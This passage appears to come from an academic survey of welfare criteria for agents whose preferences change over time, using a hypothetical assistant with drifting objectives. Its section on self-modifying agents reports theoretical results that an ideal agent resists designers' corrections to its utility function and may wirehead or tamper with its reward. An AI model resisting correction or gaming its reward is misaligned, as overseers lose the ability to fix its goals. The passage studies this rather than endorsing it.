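Asheim attributes the decision maker's problem to his naivety and inability to commit, not to his preferences. Asheim therefore also considers a case where, at any stage, the person can use a free device to commit to doing the chore at the next stage. Committing is worth 6/5, the highest payoff available from any history where the chore is undone, so committing whenever the chore is undone dominates every plan with a fixed probability of doing it. For any p below 1, the person will choose the device in equilibrium. A fully naive person would see no use for it, because he already expects to do the chore at the next stage.

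At the next stage he will regret the commitment, because doing the chore is then worth 1 to him and putting it off once more would have been worth 6/5. Asheim holds that this regret is irrelevant as long as every stage up to the commitment agreed to it. The definition implies the same, because a person who is bound has only one possible action, so every plan gives him the same payoff from then on.

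This follows because the test uses forward-looking payoffs, which depend only on what happens from a given history on. Changing a plan at a single history can therefore affect the payoffs only at that history and at those leading up to it. The preferences of the later stages that must live with a decision don't count in evaluating it.

For the chore this seems acceptable, since each stage would want the same device for itself. It is harder to accept when versions disagree about what is good. Suppose that, in the case of the assistant under external drift, the company can bind itself at the start to deliver (9,3) throughout. One plan binds the company and the other leaves it free, and both prescribe Shift at any history where the company is free. Version 0 prefers binding by 23.4 to 18. At the bound histories the company has no choice, and at the free ones the plans are identical. Binding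 therefore dominates, even though version 2 will be in force at stage 2 under either plan and will get 4.2 instead of 7.8 if the company is bound. The path-wise test would leave these plans unranked.

Node-wise dominance can thus give the decision to whichever version first has the power to bind the others. The test does not establish whether a version should have that power, so an evaluator who thinks the bound version has a claim must justify that claim on other grounds.

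### When the plans lead to different versions

With induced drift, the path-wise test ranked Keep above Shift and so hid a disagreement between versions. For a node-wise comparison we also have to say what each plan does at histories it would not itself produce. Suppose that Keep means delivering (9,3) at every history, even after the company has begun to shift, and that Shift means delivering (6,6) at stage 1 and (3,9) at stage 2, even if the company has kept the old practice until then. The payoffs from each history on are:

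| History | Version in force | Keep | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 23.4 | 18 |
| Stage 1, company has kept | 0 | 15.6 | 10.2 |
| Stage 1, company has begun to shift | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| Stage 2, company has kept throughout | 0 | 7.8 | 4.2 |
| Stage 2, company has shifted throughout | 2 | 4.2 | 7.8 |

The table omits histories where the company changes course midway, because the last row is enough to determine the result. Version 0 prefers Keep, while version 2 prefers continuing Shift to returning to the old practice, so neither plan dominates. The path-wise tie at stage 2 came from comparing the 7.8 in the fourth row with the 7.8 in the fifth. Each row here uses only one objective, so rescaling version 2's weights would not change the result.

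The path-wise test therefore indicated a conflict in the chore example, where all the stages agreed on what to do, and missed the disagreement between versions under induced drift, indicating agreement instead. In both cases it compared payoffs at two positions that nobody could choose between. A higher number for one stage than for another is evidence of a preference only if a single objective produced both numbers and both futures were still open at that point.

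### Histories that neither plan reaches

The last row of the table prevents Keep from dominating Shift, but the company would never reach that history if it followed Keep. We can amend Keep so that the company delivers (9,3) as long as it has never begun to shift, and otherwise follows Shift. The amended plan produces the same path as Keep. It still beats Shift at the start and at the two histories where the company has kept the old practice. At every other history it ties with Shift, so it dominates Shift.

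Version 2 objected to a reversal after the company had shifted. Its preferences don't count in deciding whether to shift at all, since it comes into force only if the company does. The amended plan therefore wins on version 0's preferences alone. That may be the right basis for a decision, but it isn't agreement among all three versions. Under external drift the amendment would not help, because version 2 is in force at stage 2 even if the company has followed Keep and retained the old practice throughout, and it objects at that point.

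Unreached histories can block a ranking even when preferences are time consistent. In the chore example with β = 1, one plan is to do the chore at stage 0 but, if that fails, never to do it. Another is to wait at stage 0 and do it as soon as possible after that. Judged from stage 0, the first plan has a value of 3 and the second 2.4. Judged from stage 1 with the chore undone, the first has a value of 0 and the second 3. The node-wise test therefore leaves the two unranked, although an ordinary analysis from stage 0 would pick the first. The plan of doing the chore at the earliest opportunity, whatever has happened, dominates both. So the test reduces to the ordinary criterion for finding the best plan, but not for comparing every pair of plans.

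There are reasons to count unreached histories, although an evaluator who cares only about the path could ignore them. People make mistakes, and chance may lead to a history that no plan was meant to reach. Whether a departure from the plan is worthwhile also depends on what later stages would do after it. *Optimal Equilibria for Time-Inconsistent Stopping Problems in Continuous Time* (2017) gives another reason.

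That paper studies decisions about when to stop, and it requires the chosen plan to be best at every possible state. If the best plan varied from state to state, a person who picked a plan for today's state could want a different plan after reaching another state, and the inconsistency would return in the choice of plan.

### Past outcomes

Leaving out past outcomes matters less here than in the path-wise test, because all plans compared at a history share the same past. If the past affects what someone wants next, the preferences at that history can reflect it.

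The test cannot take into account how well a stage has been treated compared with others. Suppose version 2 inherits a record that scores very poorly under that version's weights, and an evaluator wants to compensate by giving it more of what it values now. Node-wise dominance offers no way to do this, because it uses the record only to identify which version is in force and which options remain, and it never compares one stage's gains with another's.

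### Disagreement that remains

Requiring agreement at every history is demanding, and this test too ignores the size of a disagreement. O'Donoghue and Rabin's complaint that one nearly indifferent self can block a ranking therefore also applies here, whenever that self actually faces the choice.

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, accept a similar limitation in their choice-based criterion. Roughly, it ranks x above y only if a person never chooses y when x is available. If the person sometimes chooses x and sometimes y, it gives no ranking. They show that, under weak assumptions, any criterion that makes finer distinctions sometimes overrules what people choose.

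In some settings a single plan is nevertheless best at every history. Huang and Zhou (2017), in *The Optimal Equilibrium for Time-Inconsistent Stopping Problems*, look for such a plan among those that each stage would follow if it expected the other stages to follow them too. In one of their examples, a person holds a prize worth 1, which she can cash in once. In each period the prize has an even chance of rising to 2 and staying there. Her preferences amount to present bias with β = 7/12 and δ just below 1. If she expects to cash in at the next stage whatever happens, waiting is worth about (7/12) × 1.5 = 7/8, so she takes the 1 now. If she expects to hold out for the 2, waiting is worth nearly 7/6, so she waits.

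Both plans sustain themselves, but holding out dominates because it is better while the prize is worth 1 and equally good once it is worth 2. Huang and Zhou prove that a broad class of stopping problems has a self-sustaining plan that dominates the others, given some continuity conditions and a condition on discounting. If λ(t) is the weight on a payoff t periods away, discounting must satisfy λ(i)λ(j) ≤ λ(i + j). This holds whenever people are less impatient about distant delays than about near ones, as they are under present bias.

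The stages in these problems all value the prize the same way and disagree only about timing, as in Caliendo and Findley's commitment models. The theorem gives no reason to expect a dominant plan when versions disagree about what makes an answer good.

Huang and Zhou compare only plans that the stages would carry out. Asheim's definition has no such restriction, so his ranking can place a plan the stages would not carry out above one they would. The best fixed-probability plan for the chore is to do it with a probability of about 0.72 at each stage, which is worth about 1.03 at every history in which the chore is still undone. That plan dominates the sophisticated person's own plan, which is worth 1. But nobody with these preferences would follow it, because if the present stage knew that each later stage would do the chore with probability 0.72, waiting would be worth about 1.11 and it would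 wait.

A plan with definite dates does better on this point. Suppose the person does the chore at even-numbered stages if it is still undone, and waits at odd-numbered ones. This plan is worth 1 at even stages and 6/5 at odd ones, so it also dominates the sophisticated plan, and no stage gains by departing from it. Skipping the chore at an even stage would delay it by two stages, which is worth only 0.96. Asheim sets such patterns aside as perhaps unconvincing. The same plan with odd and even exchanged is equally stable, and the test cannot rank the two, since each stage prefers the one that lets it wait. In *Individual and Collective Time-Consistency*, Asheim (1997) had already used the same dominance relation, but to narrow down which plans a person could be expected to keep.

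## Whether later stages would carry out the plan

The highest-ranked plan can still fail, because a later version may do something else once that version is in force. Strotz advised a person who cannot bind himself to choose the best plan among those he will actually follow. Economists call this consistent planning. It is usually formalized as the Strotz–Pollak equilibrium, named also after Robert Pollak, who took up the problem in 1968.

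### Working back from the last stage

If there is a last stage, a planner can find such a plan by backward induction. *Liberal parentalism* (Heifetz, Minelli and Polemarchakis, 2020) sets out the procedure for any number of stages. For every history that could lead to the last stage, the planner finds the choice that is best by that stage's objective. The planner then finds the best choice for the stage before it, by that stage's own objective, given how the last stage will respond to each option. Repeating this back to the first stage produces a full plan in which no stage can gain by changing its own choice while later stages follow the plan.

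Suppose that, for the assistant under external drift, each stage can deliver any of the outcomes the first table lists for it. Version 2 values its three outcomes, (9,3), (3,9) and (6,9), at 4.2, 7.8 and 8.4, so it delivers (6,9) whatever the company does at stage 1. Version 1 therefore only has to compare its own outcomes, and it picks (9,6), worth 7.5, over (9,3) and (6,6), each worth 6. Stage 0 has nothing to choose. The company therefore follows Compromise without enforcement.

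Neither later stage would carry out Keep. Version 0 would not object to the change at stage 1, because it also values (9,6) above (9,3), at 8.4 against 7.8. The conflict is at stage 2, where version 0 prefers (9,3) and version 2 rejects it. If version 0 could bind its successors to any combination, it would choose (9,3), (9,6) and (9,3), for a total of 24. Binding them would give version 0 1.2 more than the 22.8 it gets from Compromise, but would halve version 2's payoff from 8.4 to 4.2.

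Backward induction is easy here because no stage's choice affects what later stages want or can do. Heifetz and colleagues work through a case where one stage's choice does affect later stages. A child has to finish a chore of size 3 in three days, and doing an amount x in a day takes up x² hours of leisure. On each day the child counts hours lost on that day and earlier days in full, and hours lost on later days at half. On day 3 he does whatever is left. On day 2 he does a third of what remains, because an hour lost on day 3 counts only half as much to him. Foreseeing this, he does about 0.65 on day 1, which leads to about 0.78 on day 2 and 1.57 on day 3.

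### Whether every stage could do better

The child follows this plan without help, yet he would be better off on all three days if someone bound him to do 0.7, 0.8 and 1.5. The hours lost, weighted as he weights them on each day, are:

| Day | Left to himself | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.957 | 1.935 |
| 2 | 2.263 | 2.255 |
| 3 | 3.488 | 3.380 |

On day 1 he is willing to work a little more if he knows he will also work more on day 2. On day 2 he gains because he inherits less of the chore. But he could not reach this path by himself, because with 2.3 of the chore left on day 2, he would do 0.77 instead of the 0.8 the path requires.

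Heifetz and colleagues compare paths, as the path-wise test does, but each day's payoff covers the whole path, including what has already happened. The node-wise test would not rank the two plans, because the child objects on day 2 once he has done 0.7.

They prove that this case is typical. Suppose choices can vary continuously and payoffs are smooth functions of them. Then, for an open and dense set of possible payoff functions, no equilibrium path whose choices all lie strictly inside their ranges is Pareto-optimal. This means that if such an equilibrium is optimal, an arbitrarily small change in preferences can make it non-optimal, and any further change that is small enough leaves it non-optimal. Preferences that never change are one exception.

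With two stages, the second makes the choice that suits it best, so a small change to that choice leaves it almost no worse off. If the first stage wanted a different choice, a change in that direction benefits it in proportion to the size of the change. The first stage can then give up a small part of that gain by changing its own action in the second stage's favour, which leaves both better off. This works only if the second stage cares about what the first one did.

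The assistant does not meet that condition. Version 2's forward-looking payoff depends only on the outcome at stage 2, and Compromise already gives it the best outcome on its list, so the company can offer it nothing in return for a concession. Compromise is therefore Pareto-optimal by the path-wise test, and it is also the plan the versions carry out. The theorem does not apply because each stage chooses from a short list.

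The result is more complicated if the child is naive and believes on day 1 that his present bias will vanish overnight. He then expects to do 0.6, 1.2 and 1.2, at a weighted cost of 1.8, the lowest possible by his day 1 preferences. Any other path that a parent honestly announces will disappoint him, so Heifetz and colleagues conclude that no intervention improves on every day's payoff. They propose choosing an intervention that minimizes the largest disappointment on any day.

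Their conclusion depends on measuring day 1 by what the child expects to do. He will actually do 0.6, 0.8 and 1.6, at weighted costs of 1.96, 2.28 and 3.56 on the three days. The path of 0.7, 0.8 and 1.5 has a lower weighted cost on all three days, so the intervention would pass under Asheim's rule that payoffs must reflect actual behaviour.

A sophisticated person can also do well without intervention under some conditions. In *A note on the welfare of a sophisticated time-inconsistent decision-maker*, Kodritsch compares courses of action by how they serve the sequence of selves, so the Pareto notion is again path-wise. In problems with a finite horizon and no indifference, the equilibrium is Pareto-optimal if preferences are "essentially consistent", a condition from Hammond (1976).

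Essential consistency roughly rules out cases where a person ranks A above B and B above C, but giving up B leaves the choice between A and C to a later self who prefers C. Asheim's chore is one such case, where A means doing the chore at the next stage, B means doing it now, and C means doing it two stages from now. Preferences can change a good deal without creating this pattern, and without it, a person who foresees the changes has no reason to settle for B.

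Kodritsch also shows that, in problems with a certain history-independence property, if an equilibrium outcome is not Pareto-optimal, another equilibrium outcome dominates it. The person then needs only a way to settle on the better equilibrium, not a commitment device. The child with the three-day chore has no better equilibrium to settle on, because each of his daily problems has a single best answer, which leaves only one equilibrium. Zhang (2023), in *Is a Sophisticated Agent Always a Wise One?*, constructs a continuous-time example in which another course of action also dominates the unique equilibrium.

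### When there is no last stage

Even a short problem can have several equilibria if some stage is indifferent. Suppose that the company cannot deliver the Compromise outcomes. Version 2 will choose (3,9), but version 1 values (9,3) and (6,6) equally and may choose either. Version 0 prefers (9,3), by 7.8 to 6. Following Strotz's advice would mean picking that plan, because it is the better of the two that the versions would carry out, but both plans are equilibria. Asheim argued in 1997 that consistent planning therefore requires a refinement, an extra condition that rules out some equilibria.

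With no last stage, the problem is more serious because backward induction has nowhere to start. Each stage's best choice depends on what it expects later stages to do, and different expectations can each turn out to be correct. Nozawa (2015), in *A Computation Procedure for Reconsideration-Proof Equilibria*, takes an example from Kocherlakota (1996). Each stage picks a number x between 0 and 1. The payoff for that period is √x times the number the next stage picks, and every stage cares about the discounted payoffs from its own period on. If a stage expects all its successors to pick 0, it gets 0 whatever it does, so it may as well pick 0 too, but if it expects them to pick 1, its best choice is 1.

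Ekeland and Lazrak find a continuum of equilibria in their model of successive governments. The economy's capital stock can settle at any level within an interval, depending on what each government expects of the next. The interval shrinks to a point if the government discounts the future at the same rate as private individuals. To choose among these equilibria, they suppose that all the governments agree on one equilibrium, which leads to the highest long-run capital stock.

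Kocherlakota's own condition, reconsideration-proofness, has a weak and a strong form. As Nozawa restates it, a plan is weakly reconsideration-proof if it is an equilibrium after every history and has the same forward-looking payoff at every history. It is strongly reconsideration-proof if no weakly reconsideration-proof plan has a higher payoff. In the example, always picking 0 and always picking 1 both meet the weak condition, with scaled payoffs of 0 and 1, but only the second plan meets the strong one.

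The equal-payoff requirement comes from asking what a person would do on reaching a history where the plan gives her a lower payoff than it would at another history. She could start again as if she were at the better history, and only the stage that is reconsidering would have to agree. The argument assumes that every history presents the same problem and that every stage uses the same utility function. It therefore does not apply to the assistant, where 22.8, 15 and 8.4 are totals computed with different weights over different numbers of stages.

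Asheim's refinement belongs to a family that Frug and Gavan (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Stability-Based Equilibria in Infinite Horizon*, adapt to cases where some parties know more than others. They sort the equilibria of the whole problem, and of every problem that can follow from it, into those that are revision-proof and those that are not. The sorting must meet two conditions:

- Internal stability: a revision-proof equilibrium leads only to revision-proof equilibria, and at no point it reaches is there another revision-proof equilibrium that dominates it.
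- External stability: any other equilibrium leads, with positive probability, to a point where a revision-proof equilibrium dominates it.

The definition is circular on purpose. A proposed revision counts only if the parties would not later revise it in turn.

Whether a plan is revised then depends on who must agree. Frug and Gavan require the agreement of everyone present when the revision takes place, including each type of informed party, and at least one of them must strictly gain. Asheim used node-wise dominance, which requires agreement at every history still to come. The difference matters in the chore example. One of the two equilibria with definite dates described earlier has the person do the chore at even-numbered stages, and the other has them do it at odd-numbered stages. A stage that is due to do the chore would like to switch to the other plan and wait, but the next stage would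 then have to do it instead.

Under node-wise dominance, the next stage's objection blocks the switch, so both plans with definite dates pass. The plan of doing the chore with probability 1/2 at each stage fails because each of those plans dominates it. The results are reversed if we apply Kocherlakota's condition to the histories where the chore is undone. The plans with definite dates fail because their payoffs vary, and the fixed-probability plan passes because it is worth 1 throughout. Both refinements are meant to identify plans that a person would keep, but they disagree because only Kocherlakota's condition allows a stage to reconsider alone.

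Ales and Sleet (2014), in *Revision proofness*, study infinite games played by a dynasty. They require a plan to withstand joint deviations by several players, and only the players taking part in a deviation have to agree to it. This rules out some plans that depend on threats. Suppose each generation of a family saves only because it expects its descendants to stop saving if it does not. Once a generation has failed to save, its descendants may all do better by saving anyway. In general, a path is not revision-proof if it can be sustained only by threatening a return to paths with lower payoffs than some alternative.

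Freedom to make revisions that everyone welcomes can leave everyone worse off. In Frug and Gavan's example, a slightly biased adviser will learn a number between 0 and 1 in two steps, first whether it is above 0.4 and then its exact value. Before either step, both the adviser and the client want the adviser to report the first result and nothing more. But if the report is "above 0.4", both would gain from a further message about whether the number is above 0.45. An adviser who learns that the number is below 0.4 and foresees this further message would rather claim that it is above 0.4, so the client can't believe the first report. The only revision-proof plan is for the adviser to stay silent at first and later report whether the number is above 0.25, which both parties rank below the original plan at the outset.

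Frug and Gavan also build an infinite-horizon version in which no sorting satisfies both conditions, although one exists whenever they cut the game off at a finite date. Without such a sorting, it is impossible to say whether a given equilibrium is revision-proof. An evaluator may therefore be unable to use this kind of refinement to determine whether later versions will keep to a plan, and may do better to fix a finite horizon.

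### When a version can write its successor

The discussion so far has assumed that each version must take its successors' objectives as given. If a version can choose those objectives, it can try to secure its plan by installing a successor whose objectives favor carrying out that plan. Omohundro argued in 2008 that a sufficiently intelligent system would preserve its goals because they are more likely to be achieved if its future versions share them.

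Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, examine this argument mathematically. Their agent is an idealised system that picks, at each step, both an action in the world and the utility function it will use at the next step. (In a parallel model it picks its next policy directly.) What it does depends on how it computes the value of a choice. For an agent they call realistic, the value of taking action a and installing policy π′ is

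E[u_t + γV_t(π′)],

where u_t is the present utility function, γ is a constant discount factor and V_t(π′) is the value, still by u_t, of what π′ will actually do. An ignorant agent also uses u_t but predicts that its present policy will go on choosing. A hedonistic agent judges each future outcome by the utility function it will have adopted by then.

The assistant shows the difference. Suppose that version 0 can either keep its weights of 0.8 and 0.2 throughout or install version 2's weights for stage 2. Each stage then delivers the outcome on its list that its own weights favour. If version 0 keeps its weights, the outcomes are (9,3), (9,6) and (9,3). If it installs version 2's weights, the last outcome becomes (6,9). Without discounting, the totals it computes are:

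| Type of agent | Keeps its weights | Installs version 2's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 24.0 | 24.6 |
| Ignorant | 24.0 | 24.0 |
| Realistic | 24.0 | 22.8 |

The hedonistic agent makes the change because version 2 will value (6,9) at 8.4, while version 0 values its own favourite at 7.8. It could do even better by installing an objective that gives every outcome the highest possible score, which Everitt and colleagues prove is an optimal policy for such an agent. Their example is a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to set its utility to 1 whatever happens on the board. The path-wise test has the same weakness under induced drift.

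The ignorant agent is indifferent between the options because it expects to deliver (9,3) at stage 2 either way. It does not foresee that a successor with different weights will choose differently. It may therefore change itself by accident, for example by damaging its own circuits. The realistic agent foresees the successor's choice and evaluates it using the present weights, so it rejects the change.

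Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent's initial policy is optimal by the realistic value function, every later policy it adopts will choose actions that are just as good by the original utility function. Suppose the agent is considering a successor policy that would act worse than its present one after some observation. Because the agent gives every possible observation some probability, the successor has a strictly lower expected value, so an agent that chooses optimally will not install it. The same argument applies at every later step.

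Hibbard (2012) had earlier proved a narrower result in *Model-based Utility Functions*. His agent also chooses an action together with the policy it will use next, and he shows that it always keeps its present policy. If a different policy were strictly better after some history, it would have to do better than the present one after some observation. But by definition the present policy makes the best available choice after that observation, including the choice of its successor.

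Hibbard assumes that the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement. His result depends heavily on this rule, and Everitt and colleagues point out that the result also holds for ignorant agents, which see no improvement in any change. In their own theorem, the agent may break ties in any way, so it may replace its policy, but only with one that does equally well in the situations that actually arise. The replacement might act badly after histories that the agent's own choices rule out.

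Both results rely on constant discounting. With present bias, a successor that keeps the same discounting formula can act against the present stage's wishes. In the chore example, the person most wants to do the chore at the next stage, but a successor with the same β would put it off again, while one with β = 1 would do it at once. A realistic agent in this position would therefore change its successor's discounting, which would serve the same purpose as Asheim's commitment device.

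The models also restrict who can change the agent. Hibbard assumes that the environment cannot read or alter the agent's program, and Everitt and colleagues consider only changes that the agent makes to itself. They assume that the agent knows what each modification would do, and that its beliefs about the world do not depend on the modifications it has made. Their theorem does not rule out other ways of gaining a high score. The realistic chess program would leave its utility function alone, but it might tamper with the board program to receive a reward without winning. These theorems are about ideal maximisers, and experiments are needed to find out how trained AI models respond to a changed objective.

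### Whether the objective deserves to be kept

The realistic agent keeps its objective because it uses that objective to judge the alternatives. The same argument applies to any starting objective. If version 2 came first and could write its successors, it would keep its weights of 0.2 and 0.8, because installing version 0's weights for stage 2 would reduce that stage's value from 8.4 to 4.2. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer version 0's objective to version 2's. It implies that whichever objective comes first will tend to persist.

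Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's performance by its initial utility function, assuming it captures what the designers want. They acknowledge that preventing self-modification helps little if that function was bad to begin with. If the designers made a mistake and later try to correct it, a realistic agent will resist, because the corrected agent would do worse by the original function.

A similar problem arises if the designers intend the utility function to change as the agent learns what people value. Everitt and colleagues expect a realistic agent to turn itself into one that no longer learns, because it judges any revised function by its current one. An agent can still be fully open to new evidence about the facts while rejecting every change to its utility function. Hibbard notes that the agent cannot assess a better model of the world by looking ahead with its present model,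 so it has to learn one from what has already happened, and his proof does not rule this out.

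## Approving one change at a time by the standard then in force

Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent predicts everything a successor would go on to do before installing it. People who approve a new version of a policy usually only compare it with current practice, judging both by the current objective, and put off considering later changes. After ten such approvals, nobody has chosen the sequence as a whole, and perhaps nobody has compared the tenth version with the first.

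If the objective were fixed, approving changes one at a time would not matter, because ten improvements in a row add up to one larger improvement. If the objective changes, a person can welcome every step and still end up where he started. Carl Christian von Weizsäcker (2005), in *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*, finds it hard to call such a process progress. He asks which kinds of changing preferences rule out such circles, a question he first answered in 1971 for a consumer with only two goods.

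### Preferences that adapt to the current position

The theory concerns a consumer whose tastes depend on what he is used to. If he keeps buying a basket of goods x, his preferences settle on ρ(x), the preferences induced by x. In the simplest version of the theory, the "class-room model", this takes one period, so last period's basket induces this period's preferences. For a policy, the practice it has been following takes the place of the basket.

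In the variant where each version's weights match what its predecessor delivered, the assistant has induced preferences. Each of (9,3) and (3,9) then beats the other by the weights it induces, so those weights alone give an evaluator no reason to switch from one to the other.

Suppose a consumer could get from the first position in such a pair to the second by smaller steps, each of which he would welcome with the tastes he has by then, but could not get back by steps of this kind. Von Weizsäcker (2013), in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, suggests that the second position is then, in one sense, better.

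An improvement sequence is a series x0, x1, …, xT in which each position is better than the one before it, according to the preferences induced by the one before. It is circular if it returns to its start. Preferences are adaptive if, for any x and y,

if y is better than x by ρ(x), then y is better than x by ρ(y),

and the same holds with "at least as good" in place of "better". Someone who lives in Berlin and would rather live in Paris will still prefer Paris once she has moved there. Fixed preferences meet this condition trivially. A person with the opposite, "anti-adaptive" kind of preferences might long for Berlin as soon as she reached Paris, and could go back and forth for ever while welcoming every move.

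To give improvement sequences some normative weight, von Weizsäcker adds an improvement axiom. If people can choose between an improvement sequence and staying where they are, they choose the sequence, even though they know that it will change their tastes. The axiom applies only if they expect that such sequences never return to their start. This axiom is the only place where he compares different preferences. Other economists have used "meta-preferences", which rank the preferences a person might have, but he objects that these are also fixed, so the theory would again rest on fixed preferences.

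### Small steps towards a position first rejected

An example with two goods shows how a series of steps can reach a place that the consumer would not have jumped to. Let z be the amount of good 1 he buys for each unit of good 2, p the price of good 1 relative to good 2, and w the ratio he is used to. Von Weizsäcker assumes the demand function

z = b·w^μ·p^(−1/γ),

where b is a constant, μ measures the influence of habit and 1/γ is the elasticity of substitution, meaning how strongly the ratio responds to the relative price while tastes stay the same. He takes μ = 1/2 and γ = 2. Let b be 1, and suppose that both goods cost the same at first, so the consumer buys equal amounts.

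If the price of good 1 then falls to a quarter of its previous level, he at once buys twice as much of good 1 as of good 2. In the class-room model, the new habit raises the ratio to 2.83 in the next period, then to 3.36 and 3.67, and in the long run to 4. The elasticity is therefore 1/2 in the short run and 1 in the long run.

One utility function that produces these purchases is 2√w / (w/x1 + 1/x2), where x1 and x2 are the amounts of the two goods. It gives these values to three baskets:

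| Basket | Used to (4,4) | Used to (7,3) | Used to (15,2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4,4) | 4.00 | 3.67 | 2.58 |
| (7,3) | 4.20 | 4.58 | 3.90 |
| (15,2) | 3.53 | 4.66 | 5.48 |

A consumer used to (4,4) would refuse to switch directly to (15,2), which he values at only 3.53. But he would accept (7,3), and once he was used to that, he would accept (15,2), which he would then value at 4.66, compared with 4.58 for (7,3). Once used to (15,2), he would not accept either of the earlier baskets. The answer to both of von Weizsäcker's questions is therefore yes, and (15,2) is the better basket by his standard.

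### When a series cannot return to its start

The first theorem gives conditions under which adaptive preferences rule out circular improvement sequences in general. It makes three assumptions:

- Continuity: if one basket is better than another, small enough changes in the baskets or in the preferences do not reverse the ranking.
- Non-satiation: a basket with more of every good is always better.
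- Regularity: with two goods, if two different preferences each have an indifference curve through the same basket, the curves either coincide or meet only at that basket.

With more than two goods, the regularity condition must hold in every plane that contains the origin and two baskets. Also, if x, y, z is an improvement sequence, some mixture of x and z must be able to replace y as the middle step. Von Weizsäcker defends this second condition by arguing that people who resist change should not need a detour through y when a more direct route would involve less change.

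A short proof shows that the consumer cannot return to his starting basket if utilities for different tastes share a scale on which each basket scores highest with the tastes it induces. The table above uses such a scale, so the highest number in each row is on the diagonal. Each accepted step raises the consumer's utility, measured by his present tastes, and adaptation then raises it again or leaves it unchanged. In the table, the first step raises it from 4.00 to 4.20 and adaptation raises it to 4.58. The second step raises it to 4.66, and adaptation then raises it to 5.48. Because utility rises with every step and never falls during adaptation, it cannot return to its starting value, as it would if he went back to his starting basket and adapted to it.

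The full proof does not need a common scale. With two goods, a step that brings more of both can be merged with the step before it. Every remaining step gives up some of one good for more of the other. If all these trades go in the same direction, the consumer ends up with more of one good than he started with, so he has not returned to his starting point. If one trade reverses the direction of the trade before it, regularity and adaptive preferences together imply that he would have accepted the two as a single step. Merging steps repeatedly would reduce any circular sequence to one move away and one move back, which adaptive preferences exclude by definition. With more than two goods, the proof uses mixtures to replace the intermediate baskets until the whole sequence lies in one plane, then applies the two-good result.

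The second theorem assumes that there are no circular sequences. It keeps continuity and non-satiation, drops regularity, and also assumes that a consumer with a given budget and given prices always settles on the same basket in the long run, whatever his initial tastes. Under these conditions, preferences are adaptive, and there is a single function V such that V(y) > V(x) exactly when an improvement sequence leads from x to y.

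The proof uses the consumer's long-run purchases. Suppose he settles on y at prices that would have let him buy x. If he started from x at those prices, each period's purchase would be an improvement by his tastes at the time and would bring him closer to y. So an improvement sequence leads from x to y whenever his long-run purchases show that y is preferred to x. If no such sequence is circular, his long-run purchases are consistent with one another, and by a standard result in consumer theory, some fixed utility function would explain them all. In the two-good example, V can be √(x1x2), which gives the table's diagonal values of 4.00, 4.58 and 5.48.

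Von Weizsäcker calls V a "quasi-utility function" because it looks like an ordinary fixed objective but indicates which positions a series of accepted steps could reach. It can disagree with the preferences held at a given position. For example, the consumer used to (4,4) ranks (15,2) last.

Both theorems assume that tastes adapt fully before the next change. If tastes adapt gradually while the basket is still changing, von Weizsäcker proves the first theorem only by also assuming that utility never falls as tastes adapt to a constant basket. A company that replaced its policy before anyone had adapted to the previous one could not rely on the theorem without that assumption.

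### A series that does return

With only two positions, adaptive preferences are enough to prevent a circle, because the definition forbids a welcomed move out followed by a welcomed move back. Three positions are enough to make one possible. Suppose the company also scores its assistant for speed, and can choose among three practices. Practice 1 leads to a weight of 0.8 on accuracy, practice 2 to 0.8 on approval and practice 3 to 0.8 on speed, with 0.1 on each of the other two scores:

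| Practice (accuracy, approval, speed) | Weights after practice 1 | Weights after practice 2 | Weights after practice 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: (6,3,9) | 6.0 | 3.9 | 8.1 |
| 2: (9,6,3) | 8.1 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| 3: (3,9,6) | 3.9 | 8.1 | 6.0 |

Practice 1 leads the company to rank the practices 2, 1, 3 from best to worst. Practice 2 leads it to rank them 3, 2, 1, and practice 3 leads it to rank them 1, 3, 2. (Three people with these rankings would produce a voting cycle.) Starting from practice 1, the company approves practice 2 by 8.1 to 6.0. Once the weights have adapted, it still prefers practice 2 to practice 1, by 6.0 to 3.9. The same figures apply to the moves from 2 to 3 and from 3 back to 1. The company therefore returns to practice 1 after approving every change both before and after making it.

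These preferences are adaptive by the formal definition. Only three pairs contain a practice that is better than the other by the weights the other induces, and in each pair that practice is still better after the move, by the weights it induces itself. Von Weizsäcker gives the same cycle, with three baskets, to explain why his theorem needs further assumptions.

The regularity assumption, in the form needed for more than two goods, fails here. It requires that some mixture of practices 1 and 3 could replace 2 as the middle step, since the three form an improvement sequence. A short list of versions contains no mixtures. Even if the company could deliver them, they would not help, because practice 3 is worth only 3.9 under the weights that apply after practice 1, so any mixture of the two is worth less than the 6.0 the company already has. Continuity and non-satiation play no role, since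 the three practices are separate points and none is best on every score.

The cycle also needs the third score. If accuracy and approval were the only scores, with weights that sum to 1, one of the three induced weights on accuracy would lie between the other two or equal one of them. If a weighted sum ranks y above x at two different weights, it does so at every weight in between. At each step of the cycle, the new policy ranks above the old one under the weights both before and after the change, so it would also do so at the middle weight. That weight would therefore rank 2 above 1, 3 above 2 and 1 above 3, which is impossible.

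In *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability*, von Weizsäcker (2014) summarises his result as showing that improvement sequences are free of cycles if and only if preferences are adaptive. For a short list of versions with no ties, the absence of cycles implies that preferences are adaptive, but adaptive preferences do not rule out cycles. The theorem therefore does not cover a policy whose versions differ on many standards at once, unless someone can show that the mixture condition holds.

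### Whether preferences really adapt

Von Weizsäcker supports his hypothesis with evidence of habit formation. In studies of consumer demand, people who have bought more of something in the past tend to want more of it now. The kings of Prussia had trouble getting their subjects to eat potatoes, but once people were used to potatoes they preferred them to other staple foods. A person who wants fish after several days of meat seems to be a counterexample, but von Weizsäcker replies that the unit of time is too short, and that a period that covers the whole rotation of meals removes the problem.

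He also argues that people and institutions are too stable for preferences to be anti-adaptive, and he offers the success of Western societies as a kind of proof. Christoph Vanberg, in *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*, a comment on the 2014 article, replies that much human conduct is unpredictable and that institutions change all the time. Even if conduct were stable, he argues, the argument would work only if preferences had to be either adaptive or anti-adaptive, and other theories of behaviour could explain the stability just as well. Vanberg accepts that people tend to overvalue what they already have, but adds that habits often form because an activity brings rewards, and that the theory does not separate those rewards from the change in preferences.

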